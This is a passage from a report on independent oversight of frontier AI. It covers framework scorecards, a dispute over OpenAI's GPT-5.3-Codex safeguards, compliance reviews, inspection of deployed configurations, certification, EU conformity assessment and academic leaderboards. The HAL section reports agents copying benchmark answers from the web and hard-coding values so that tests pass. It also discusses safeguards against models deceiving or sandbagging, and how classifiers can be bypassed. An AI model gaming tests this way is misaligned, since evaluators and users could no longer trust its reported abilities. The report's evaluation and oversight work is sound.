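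However, the 28% for analysing risks looks too low. OpenAI alone scored 28% in that area, but on the criterion for how secure a model must be at each level of capability, it scored 10% while G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90%. A company that combined the best answers should therefore score above 28%, and the overall 51% is probably too low as well.

### From a quotation to a score

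One criterion is whether a company states the most risk it is willing to accept in each area it monitors, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Describing a scenario is enough. Meta received the highest score, 75%. Its framework lists catastrophic outcomes that the company "must strive to prevent", including widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI received 50%. It gave a figure for misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but none for loss of control over a model. Google DeepMind, which referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it, received 10%.

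Meta's list doesn't indicate how likely an outcome would have to be before Meta considered the risk too high. Meta scored only 10% on a separate criterion that requires probability as well as severity. Because Stelling and colleagues published their quotations and reasons, a critic could argue without Meta's help that a list of outcomes without probabilities isn't a statement of acceptable risk, and that 75% was generous.

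Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of review grades documents rather than conduct. A company that manages risk well will score badly if it writes little about it, and one that promises a lot will score well even if it does little. For example, xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Stelling and colleagues also accept that a company could define a danger threshold clearly and still set it far too high.

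The researchers reply that companies should put these practices in writing. That is a good reason to publish the scores, since outsiders can hold a company only to promises they can read, but the table doesn't rank the companies by safety. Meta comes out slightly ahead of Google DeepMind here, whereas AI Lab Watch, a rating project that also looks at evidence outside the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The researchers did this work at SaferAI, which had helped write G42's framework. They disclose this, and readers can check the reasons for G42's high marks, but a separate team should have scored that company.

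Scores also go out of date when companies revise their frameworks. In August 2025 xAI replaced "would" with "may" in much of its framework and dropped a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards. Anthropic's score of 34% applies to its May 2025 policy. In February 2026 the company issued a new version that dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally, and it explained the change at length. Anyone checking whether a company followed its framework therefore has to establish which version applied at the time.

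### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Since January 2026, the California law SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. It also forbids misleading statements about compliance, and a violation can cost up to $1 million. Within weeks, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February. Altman called it OpenAI's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework (Fortune, 2026). For models with high cyber risk, the framework requires safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

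OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes other safeguards for the model, such as training it to refuse clearly malicious requests, like stealing credentials, and diverting suspicious traffic to a less capable model. These target users who want to attack someone, so they don't address the complaint.

OpenAI replied that the framework requires the disputed safeguards only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report it released with GPT-5.3-Codex. It also said that the model had not shown long-range autonomy in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this autonomy.

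Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nolan reported at the time that California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

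OpenAI treated uncertainty about GPT‑5.3‑Codex's abilities in two different ways. According to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but treated it as if it did. OpenAI also lacked a definitive test for autonomy, but there it assumed that the model fell short, which meant it did not have to add the extra safeguards. That assumption could be defensible if the indirect tests gave a clear answer, but an explanation published with the model is weak evidence of what the rule meant before the release. The Midas Project could raise a serious question using public documents, but it needed OpenAI's internal records to settle that question.

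### The records and interviews that could settle it

In a third-party compliance review, an outsider can see such records. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sets out how one could work. It distinguishes a compliance review from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is strong enough to control the risks. A favourable compliance review would show that OpenAI had followed its rules on high cyber risk, but not that those rules were adequate.

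Governance reviewers sort evidence into four kinds. Structural evidence, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural evidence, such as internal reports and approval emails, shows how it puts those intentions into practice. Operational evidence comes from interviewing staff, attending meetings and watching people work. Technical evidence includes test results, system logs and the model itself.

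To check whether OpenAI followed the disputed rule, a reviewer would want:

- each dated version of the framework, plus internal drafts and messages about the clause
- the Capabilities Report that the framework requires staff to send to the Safety Advisory Group, with the full results of the autonomy tests
- the group's minutes and recommendation, including any disagreement
- the email or ticket that approved the release, and its date
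- configuration records and logs that show which safeguards were running at launch
- an interview with the person in charge of the release process
- private interviews with the people who wrote the clause and those who ran the autonomy tests

The drafts and messages could decide the argument about wording by showing when someone at OpenAI first explained the clause this way. An explanation from months before the release would support the company, but one that first appeared after the model's cyber results came in would make the complaint look much stronger. The private interviews matter because minutes may record agreement without mentioning that someone objected and then gave up.

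Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may still withhold information from reviewers because they fear retaliation, want to protect their pay or worry about breaking confidentiality agreements. A review can also create legal risk, since it may reveal that a company knew about a danger and did nothing. They suggest anonymous surveys, protection for whistleblowers and a clear explanation of what staff may tell the reviewer.

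Many commitments are too vague to check directly, so the company or a firm it hires can break them down into "controls", specific measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. In one of Homewood and colleagues' examples, the aim is to keep a safety case (a structured argument that the risk from a system is acceptable) accurate after a model's release. The controls include appointing two people to monitor it, reviewing the threats every quarter and meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random sample of the controls.

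This makes a review more consistent, but can also make the review too easy to pass. A company could appoint both monitors and hold every meeting without anyone noticing that the safety case was wrong. If the company writes its own controls, the reviewer should first check that they cover the original promise.

### Three versions of a review

Homewood and colleagues describe three levels of ambition, all involving one of the Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte), which audit nearly all large companies.

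| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
| Evidence | Structural only | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four kinds |
| Method | Judge the framework as written | Use controls for the main commitments | Use a detailed set of controls |
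| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary of the findings |
| Effect of falling short | No delay to any work | Delay certain work until a few key areas comply | Delay certain work until a wider set of key areas complies |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist version would have been little help with GPT-5.3-Codex. The reviewer could learn from an organisation chart that the Safety Advisory Group existed, but would not see the report the group received or the autonomy results. The company could also announce the review while keeping a bad result secret, and many readers would assume the company had passed.

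Homewood and colleagues think leading developers could manage either of the two less demanding versions for their first review. The middle version is far more useful than the least demanding one, because it gives the reviewer access to internal reports and the people who made the decision. But only the comprehensive version includes system logs, which the reviewer would need to confirm that a safeguard was running.

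Existing promises fall between these versions. G42 has committed to annual external audits of its compliance. In the policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic promised that an outside reviewer would check about once a year whether it had followed its procedures, but not whether those procedures had worked. None of the 12 frameworks included a promise to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, so a company could order a thorough review and still control what the public learned from it.

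### What auditors and consultancies bring

Homewood and colleagues also rated six kinds of firm that could carry out a compliance review. The ratings are their own judgements from May 2025.

| | AI expertise | Risk management | Experience of compliance reviews | Public reputation | Handling sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four accounting firms | Low | High | High | High | High |
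| AI evaluation firms | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Consulting firms | Low | High | Low | Medium | High |
| AI audit firms | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Security audit firms | Low | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Law firms | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |

No kind of firm rates high on both AI expertise and compliance reviews. An accountant knows how to sample records and trace a decision back to the person who approved it, but might not realise that an autonomy test was too easy to be informative. An AI evaluator would be more likely to notice that, but might not think to check whether someone had backdated the approval. One suggestion is therefore for an accounting firm to lead the review and hire evaluators as subcontractors. METR has since gained some relevant experience by reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, though those reviews mostly tested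 the company's arguments rather than whether it followed its own rules.

Law firms have experience with internal investigations and interviews. In many jurisdictions, legal privilege can keep what they learn confidential. That may encourage employees to speak openly, but it also gives the company a strong legal basis for withholding the findings.

### Accenture's agreement with Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic chose a consulting firm, Accenture, to place evaluators inside Anthropic, led by Accenture's AI business, Faculty (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). The announced work is all technical: evaluating and red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic added that embedded evaluators in general can verify whether a company is keeping its safety commitments, but it did not list a compliance review among Faculty's tasks.

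Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says the money will build capacity for independent evaluation, while Accenture describes it more broadly as investment in AI safety. It is unclear how much of the money will pay for evaluators at Anthropic. Even so, each company's investment would average at least $200 million a year, which is very large for this field. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit at their lowest assurance level would cost at most $600,000.

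Accenture, with about 799,000 employees and 9,000 clients, can also provide far more people than a non-profit. Faculty had about 400 staff when Accenture agreed to buy it in January, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK's Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026). METR, by comparison, has a team of six at Anthropic. Most of Accenture's employees know little about frontier models, but a company-wide review also needs people who can organise interviews and work through many records. Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI could help it judge whether safeguards work in a bank or a hospital, but is less useful for working out whether a model is hiding its goals.

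Faculty gives Accenture some of the AI expertise that consulting firms usually lack. Accenture says Faculty has tested models for some of the world's leading AI labs, though that claim comes from a press release promoting the deal. Faculty doesn't give Accenture the Big Four's long experience of formal audits, so Accenture may also need to bring in auditors if Anthropic later asks it to check compliance with Anthropic's framework.

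A bigger problem is that Accenture makes money from Anthropic's products. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that the two companies had formed a joint business group to help clients adopt Claude, with plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. A damaging report about Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. Marc Warner, the chief executive of Faculty, the evaluation business, is also Accenture's chief technology officer.

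Accenture signed a similar deal with OpenAI a week before the one with Anthropic, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025). Having several such partners makes Accenture less dependent on any one developer. But ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture also plans to evaluate other developers' models, so the same conflict could arise with them.

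Anthropic also pays Accenture directly for the evaluation. It says it does so because the work is urgent, and that pooled or government money should fund such work in the long term. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) draws attention to the contradiction in its headline. *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* (The Straits Times) reports that, on the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers said in a public letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture does not meet this condition. The letter also rules out payment that depends on the findings, but nothing in the announcement suggests that Accenture is paid this way.

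Evaluators that take no money from developers face questions too. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, is among those who doubt METR's independence, citing its links to people who work at Anthropic or invest in it. METR says that neither AI companies nor their executives fund it.

Accenture's size gives it some protection from pressure over fees. Homewood and colleagues warn that a small auditor may be lenient with a large client because it can't afford to lose the income. Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion and is unlikely to need Anthropic's evaluation fee. Accenture also sells Claude to its clients, which is a more serious conflict because that business could be worth far more than the fee and would continue after any one evaluation ended.

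The conflict would matter less in the work Anthropic has announced than in a compliance review. If Faculty reports that a safeguard stops a certain attack, another tester with access to the model can try the same attack. But readers without access to the records would have to trust Accenture's judgement if it reported that Anthropic had interpreted an ambiguous promise fairly. For a compliance review, Anthropic should hire an audit firm that doesn't sell Claude and pair it with an evaluator who can explain the tests.

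## Inspection and certification bodies and the deployed system

A governance reviewer can find the email approving a safeguard, but someone still has to check that the safeguard is running. In older industries, inspectors do this kind of work. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) traces the TÜV inspection bodies to a steam boiler that exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person and injuring several. A qualified technician could have spotted the fault, but regular inspections were not yet common. More than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first TÜV. TÜV organisations now check cars, medical devices and much else.

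Koivula and Tlaie want similar institutions for AI set up before a disaster forces their creation. The comparison with boiler inspection fits only part of the problem. A boiler inspector knew what a sound boiler looked like, and the boiler stayed much the same until someone repaired it. Nobody can describe a safe frontier model in that much detail. But inspectors are well suited to checking whether a company's servers are running the model, filters and settings that evaluators tested, because that question has a definite answer.

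### Four jobs and four standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish separate standards for inspection, testing and certification bodies. The table applies these standards to Larch, the imaginary model from the first section.

| Standard | Kind of body | What it might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection body | On 3 March, the servers we examined ran the approved version of Larch with the required classifiers |
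| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratory | Larch's classifiers blocked 97% of our test requests, within a stated margin of error |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifier of products, processes or services | Larch meets the requirements of a named scheme |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifier of management systems | The developer has an organised way of managing its AI risks |

A product certifier usually relies on tests or inspections, and someone who did not carry them out must make the final decision. A management system certifier examines the organisation instead of the product. Its certificates normally last three years, with an audit at least once a year.

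An inspection body isn't always a third party. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 also covers a company's own inspection department, which it calls Type B if the department works only for its parent company. A buyer who wants an outside opinion should look for a Type A body.

Accreditors confirm that a body can inspect, test or certify competently, impartially and consistently, as the UK government puts it. In Britain, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) does this. EU countries have national accreditation bodies that review one another's work through a European network, according to the German trade article *AI-Sicherheitszertifizierung*. Accreditation covers only a stated kind of work, so a body accredited for lifts can't use that accreditation to vouch for its work on AI.

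The UK government considered accreditation for AI assurance firms but decided in September 2025 that the market was too immature. It chose to start by developing a profession, with a code of ethics and an agreed set of skills. People could already get certificates of competence in AI assurance, but none came from a UKAS-accredited organisation, so for now British customers have to judge AI inspectors largely by reputation.

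### What an inspector would compare

An inspector of Larch would compare the live product, item by item, with a record of the setup that evaluators tested.

| Part of the configuration | What to compare | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if the file does | Server records, and a way to compute the fingerprint on a live server |
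| Instructions | The full standing instructions in each product, including versions for particular customers | Instruction files and their change history |
| Classifiers | Which ones are on, their versions, how suspicious a request must be before they block it, and what happens if one fails | Settings, and logs of blocked and unblocked requests |
| Tools | What the model can connect to, such as a web browser or an email account | Tool lists, and a test account for each product |
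| Permissions | What the model may do without a person's approval, and which customers have exemptions | Permission settings and the list of exemptions |
| Logging | What the company records, how long it keeps it and who receives alerts | Sample logs, alert records and the staff who handle them |

Small items on this list can greatly change a product. The software around GPT-6 Astra changed its score on one benchmark by more than 30 points. OpenAI reroutes suspicious GPT-5.3-Codex requests to a less capable model, so an inspector can't tell from the model name on the screen which model answered. A classifier that is turned on in the settings can also still let requests through whenever it responds too slowly.

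For that reason the inspector should also check from outside. The company could set its classifiers to block a harmless test phrase, and the inspector could then send that phrase from ordinary accounts. If the phrase gets an answer, either the settings are wrong or something is bypassing the classifiers.

Inspectors can do this work without training data and without taking a copy of the weights. Most of it is far less intrusive than METR's work inside Anthropic. It is still sensitive, because anyone who knows a classifier's exact threshold can write requests that score just below it.

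The inspector checks whether the deployed product matches the one the evaluators tested. The evaluators judge whether a classifier is good enough, so a weak one will pass inspection if it is the same one they tested.

### How many servers to check

Suppose 5% of Larch's servers are running without a required classifier, and an inspector checks servers at random. If the company has a very large number of servers, each check has a 95% chance of landing on a good one. The chance that n checks all miss the fault is:

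(1 − p)^n

Here p is the share of faulty servers. With p at 0.05, an inspector who makes 20 checks has a 36% chance of missing the fault. It takes 59 checks to bring that chance below 5%, 299 if only 1% of the servers are faulty, and 2,995 if 0.1% are.

A clean result from 59 checks supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of servers have the fault, but not that none do. If Larch handled ten million requests a day, spread evenly across its servers, a fault on 4% of them would leave 400,000 requests unfiltered every day, and the inspector could have missed it.

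The calculation also assumes that the inspector picks the servers from a complete list. Anthropic, for example, ran contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off. If the contractors had used a separate route and an inspector had sampled only the servers behind the public product, no number of checks would have found that the filters were off. An inspector should therefore first ask for a list of every route to the model, including those used by staff, contractors and cloud companies that resell it.

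That list can also reduce the number of checks needed. If a classifier is missing from a route that carries 5% of the traffic, one check on each route will find the fault, while 20 checks spread at random across all traffic will miss it 36% of the time. A sensible inspector would use both methods, because some faults affect a whole route and others only scattered servers.

Sampling is still useful when software collects the settings of every server, because the inspector otherwise has to trust that software. Directly checking a random sample of servers is a good way to test it, especially if the company doesn't know in advance which servers the inspector will choose.

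### When an update ends the finding

Brundage and colleagues warn that configuration drift can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks. They propose attaching conditions to each finding and withdrawing it automatically when any condition no longer holds. An inspector might state that a finding about Larch is valid only while the model's fingerprint, classifier versions, blocking thresholds and list of tools stay the same. If the company later gave Larch access to email, the finding would lapse that day, even if nothing had gone wrong.

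If a company changes its product every week, a yearly inspection would cover one configuration in 52. Brundage and colleagues therefore want periodic deep reviews of governance and other things that change slowly, a new review after a major release or serious incident, and continuous automatic monitoring of the rest.

But if every change ended the finding, a company might put off an urgent security fix until after its next inspection. It would be better to agree in advance on changes that don't end the finding, such as making a classifier stricter. The EU's AI Act does something similar for high-risk systems, its category for sensitive uses such as recruitment and facial recognition. The European Commission's *Article 43* page explains that a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider planned and documented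 at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

A safe range is easier to define for settings that move along a scale than for changes to the standing instructions, where one new sentence can alter how a model responds to thousands of different requests.

### Certificates an AI company can get now

The certificate that large AI companies most often announce is for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for AI management systems. Auditors read policies and risk assessments, sample records and interview staff to find out whether the company has an organised way of managing AI. They do not examine the running system, so a company could hold a valid certificate while 5% of its servers lacked a classifier, as long as it had a reasonable process for finding and correcting such faults.

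Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft also hold certificates for particular AI services. As with security certificates, the company chooses the scope, so a buyer has to check that it includes the product. If Anthropic's certificate ran for the usual three years, the company probably held it for at least part of the time that the contractors' filters were off. Nobody had asked the auditors to check filters on live traffic, so this doesn't mean they made a mistake.

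Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets rules for the bodies that issue these certificates. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1 by adding requirements for what auditors must know about AI and how to decide the length of an audit. This should make it harder for general auditors who rely on a checklist to sell certificates, but the audit still examines management and doesn't include an inspection of servers.

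UL Solutions, an American safety company best known for certifying electrical goods, also certifies products that contain AI. It wrote its own requirements for them, UL 3115, because no established UL standard covered such products (UL Solutions, 2025). A product that meets the requirements may carry the UL Mark. In March 2026, the company announced the first two certificates, which went to a Qcells agent that helps data centres manage energy and to Omniconn's software for running buildings (UL Solutions, 2026).

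UL examines the product as well as the paperwork, and says it confirmed that both systems were robust and kept people in control. It doesn't give the test conditions in the announcement or explain what would have counted as a failure. When UL launched the scheme, it noted that many AI products now improve themselves or receive updates wirelessly, so it matters which updates end a certificate, but UL doesn't specify this in either announcement.

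UL Solutions also sells advice on developing AI responsibly. ISO/IEC 17065 forbids a certifier from consulting on a product it certifies, because the certifier would be judging its own advice. UL's website describes a similar restriction for its European medical device customers. A buyer of a UL-certified AI product therefore has reason to ask whether UL advised its maker.

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also works on insurance for agents. It examines the running system more closely than ISO/IEC 42001 does, because it combines a review of policies and controls with technical tests of the agent, which an outside party repeats at least every three months. An agent that changes weekly would still go through about 13 versions between tests. Like the boiler owners' association, AIUC combines inspection with insurance.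 An insurer that has to pay for accidents has good reason to want accurate tests, but a company that promotes its own standard also benefits when many customers pass. AIUC and UL Solutions both employ people who worked on the audit proposals by Brundage and colleagues, and those proposals would increase demand for this kind of work.

HITRUST, an American organisation that began with security in health care, offers a certificate for the security of AI systems. The certificate adds as many as 44 requirements to one of HITRUST's general security assessments. Only outside firms that HITRUST has approved may do the assessment, and they need staff who have completed its training. HITRUST then reviews the firm's work and decides whether to issue the certificate, so careless assessments are more likely to be noticed.

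HITRUST assessors look for a written policy and for evidence that security measures are operating, such as settings and samples of records. This gives them a partial view of the running system. But the certificate concerns threats such as data theft or model tampering, and isn't designed to show that every server runs the filters a developer promised its users.

### When EU law requires an outside assessor

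The schemes above are voluntary, but the AI Act requires a high-risk system to pass a "conformity assessment", a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before the provider may put it on the market. For some systems, the assessor must be a notified body, an outside organization that a national authority has designated and reported to the European Commission and the other member states.

| System | Who carries out the assessment |
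|---|---|
| Biometric system, such as facial recognition, that fully applies the relevant standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometric system where the standards don't exist or the provider hasn't fully applied them | A notified body |
| Other listed uses, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring | The provider |
| Product under other EU safety laws, such as a medical device or lift | Whoever those laws require |

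"Standards" here means harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that the EU accepts as a way of meeting the law. The Commission can also issue its own specifications to fill gaps in these standards. If the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or an EU institution will use a biometric system, a public authority takes the place of the notified body.

Biometrics is the only listed use for which the Act itself can require an outside assessor, and that requirement applies largely because the relevant standards are not ready. Once they are, a company that follows them in full can assess its own facial recognition system. The Commission may extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, but must first consider how well self-assessment protects people and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

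Products don't always need an outside assessor either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, makes clear that putting a high-risk AI system inside a product doesn't in itself require a notified body. A manufacturer may still rely on harmonised standards instead if the product law allows it. Under Article 43, however, those standards or the Commission's specifications must also cover the AI Act's requirements.

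When a notified body assesses a biometric system, it examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and can run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. This assessment goes deeper than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit because it covers a particular system, but it happens before the system is sold. Later audits check that the provider is maintaining its quality management system, which is different from checking 59 live servers at random.

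#### Few assessors and later deadlines

*Article 35* (European Commission) requires the Commission to keep a public list of notified bodies. That list is a better source than company announcements for how many countries have designated bodies, and it is the authoritative one. In March 2026, DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, said it was the first body accredited to assess biometric systems under the Act. Later that month, BSI (2026), the British standards company, announced a temporary accreditation for the same work. The Dutch accreditation council granted both accreditations.

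Neither company claimed to be a notified body. Accreditation is evidence of competence, but Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Notification* that only notified bodies may legally perform these assessments. Both companies could therefore announce accreditation while no body was designated for biometric systems.

Many notified bodies have experience with medical devices, but a lot of them are hesitant about AI. Their European association, Team-NB, warned that a shortage could "massively hinder" the AI Act, according to *Euro Roundup* (Taylor, 2025). RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports from a conference that only 20 of Team-NB's 44 members were interested in designation under the Act. A BSI speaker at the conference said that guidance was scarce and competent staff were hard to recruit.

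According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the EU has since postponed the duties for the listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The EU attributes the postponement to late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment systems. The new dates are fixed, so they will apply even if the standards are late again. In that case, providers of biometric systems would all need notified bodies at the same time.

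The delay also weakens the business case for becoming an assessor. DEKRA had urged manufacturers to get certified before August 2026, but that deadline was postponed four months after DEKRA's announcement. According to Legal 500, high-risk systems already on sale before the new dates fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This gives companies a reason to release systems early and change them little.

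As a stopgap, the Omnibus lets bodies notified under existing product laws assess high-risk AI in the products those laws cover. This permission is subject to conditions and lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, ending in January 2028, about six months before the duties for such products begin. A medical device assessor that wants to continue this work will apparently need a designation under the AI Act by January 2028. To speed up designation, the Omnibus allows a single application under both laws.

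### Frontier developers' live products

Conformity assessment applies to high-risk systems, not to general-purpose models such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra, which have their own rules and a voluntary code. A recruitment tool built on one of these models can be high-risk, but the tool's provider would normally carry out the assessment itself and would rarely be able to inspect the model supplier's servers.

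The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports. One set covered security, independent evaluations and how developers monitor models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients. A company that answers with incorrect or misleading information risks a fine, but the answers are still the company's own account of its systems. If they are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

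As of the end of November 2026, no frontier developer appears to have published an outside inspection of its live configuration. METR's team at Anthropic may have enough access to do part of such an inspection, but its announced work concerns broader questions of risk. Most users have only the developer's word that a product still matches the version evaluators tested.

Inspection results would be easier to publish than many of the assessments in earlier sections. A developer could release the date, the routes and number of servers checked, the fingerprint of the approved configuration and the number of mismatches without revealing any of its thresholds or instructions. It could also publish a new fingerprint with every update, so users could see when the inspector's finding no longer applied.

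## Academic evaluators and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Academics do much of the work of checking whether tests measure what people think they measure. An inspector can confirm that a live product matches the one evaluators tested, but this means little if the test was poor. Few clients would pay for academics' checks, since they may show that a developer's best score means less than it seemed to. A university group that uses only public models can also publish its methods and raw data without a developer's permission.

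### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

A group led from Princeton University built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) to compare AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks. An agent's score depends partly on its harness (the group calls it a "scaffold"), and earlier tests paired models with harnesses in so many different ways that their scores were hard to compare. The group's program runs many agents on nine benchmarks in the same way and records each step and its cost.

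*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on programming, web browsing, science and customer service tasks, at a total cost of about $40,000. On one web-browsing benchmark, testing GPT-5 in one scaffold cost $171 and testing Claude Sonnet 4 in another cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by about two percentage points. More reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

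Some of those 21 results may be due to chance, because the group could afford only one run for most combinations. One of the benchmarks has only 50 tasks, so a score of 50% on it has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

### What the transcripts revealed

The group also saved a transcript of every run and searched some of them with Docent, an AI tool from Transluce, which is now one of the four assessors at OpenAI. In eight cases, agents had found a benchmark's answers online instead of working them out. On two science benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible values directly into their code to pass the tests. Anyone who looked only at the scores could have mistaken these shortcuts for ability.

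Very different failures also get the same score. An agent gets zero whether it declines to answer or leaks a user's credit card number. In the customer service tests, some agents booked flights with the wrong card, an error that would matter far more to an airline than a few points of accuracy.

Some failures had causes other than the model. In 40% to 56% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or missing software. The obstacle didn't always cause the failure, since agents also met one in 28% of successful runs on one of these benchmarks.

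The transcripts also showed that an official scaffold for the customer service benchmark was giving models examples from the test itself. The group had spent about $1,000 on runs with this scaffold and had to discard the results.

Because Docent, an AI tool, did the searching, people checked samples of what it flagged. They agreed with 87% of 49 flags on one benchmark, 94% of 36 on another and all 31 on a third. They did not check for shortcuts that Docent had missed, so the eight cases of copied answers are a minimum. The group has published its transcripts, so other researchers can look for more cases. It encrypts the transcripts to keep benchmark answers out of training data, and tells readers how to decrypt them.

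In mid-November 2026, Princeton University's *HAL* website listed 26,597 runs, but the group had stopped adding new models and turned to studying reliability, which includes whether an agent performs consistently when it repeats a task. The newest model among the leaderboard's top results was Claude Opus 4.5, so it can't help a buyer choose between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

It had also declared CORE-Bench solved. This benchmark tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% with the automatic grader and 95.5% after people corrected the grading. That error of almost 18 points is larger than many of the gaps between models on leaderboards.

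### Two research questions for AI agents

Developers increasingly claim that AI can do AI research, but most tests of this use tasks that a computer can mark. Some companies have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences, where the reviewers don't know who wrote them. But conference review is unreliable. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers, and found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. A company can also submit many papers and report only those that were accepted.

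In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried another method, which they call shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the main question from an unpublished paper and asked the researchers who wrote it to review the agent's work. The agent could not find the answer online, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question. All five members of the core team are at Princeton, and their co-authors include researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and several other universities.

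They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, one about measuring and controlling a model's personality traits and the other about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate because the data have changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra computing power and full internet access.

The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6. The agents did the engineering well. They fixed faults in rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results. The reviewers thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable, but the agents abandoned them after small, weak tests. In the second paper, the agent tried a few ways of using the model's internals, failed, and concluded that no such method could work.

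AI reviewing tools had flagged many of the same faults while the agents were still working. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues reran the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's scaffold. Sol spent its whole budget in just over two days, but its research had many of the same weaknesses.

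Two questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail. Even in a random sample, two failures in two attempts would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 78%. This sample was not random, because Kirgis and colleagues chose papers whose authors were willing to take part.

The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. They were co-authors of the study, and one belonged to its core team. Some of the core team publicly doubt that runaway self-improvement is near, and Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that this view could influence how they conduct the research. They invited collaborators with other views and want critics on the core team in future. The same group had earlier reported a success, in which an agent built and published an iPhone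 app.

The study's main value is its account of how the agents failed, which the team based on more than a hundred hours of reading logs. Readers can check that account against the logs for the first question, but the logs for the second were still private when the study appeared because the original paper was also private.

These results are compatible with METR's November finding that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because an agent that does the engineering well can save researchers a lot of time even if it can't complete a project alone. METR also saw unreleased models, while Kirgis and colleagues could not test even the strongest public Claude model of the time because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's ability to do frontier AI research.

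### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

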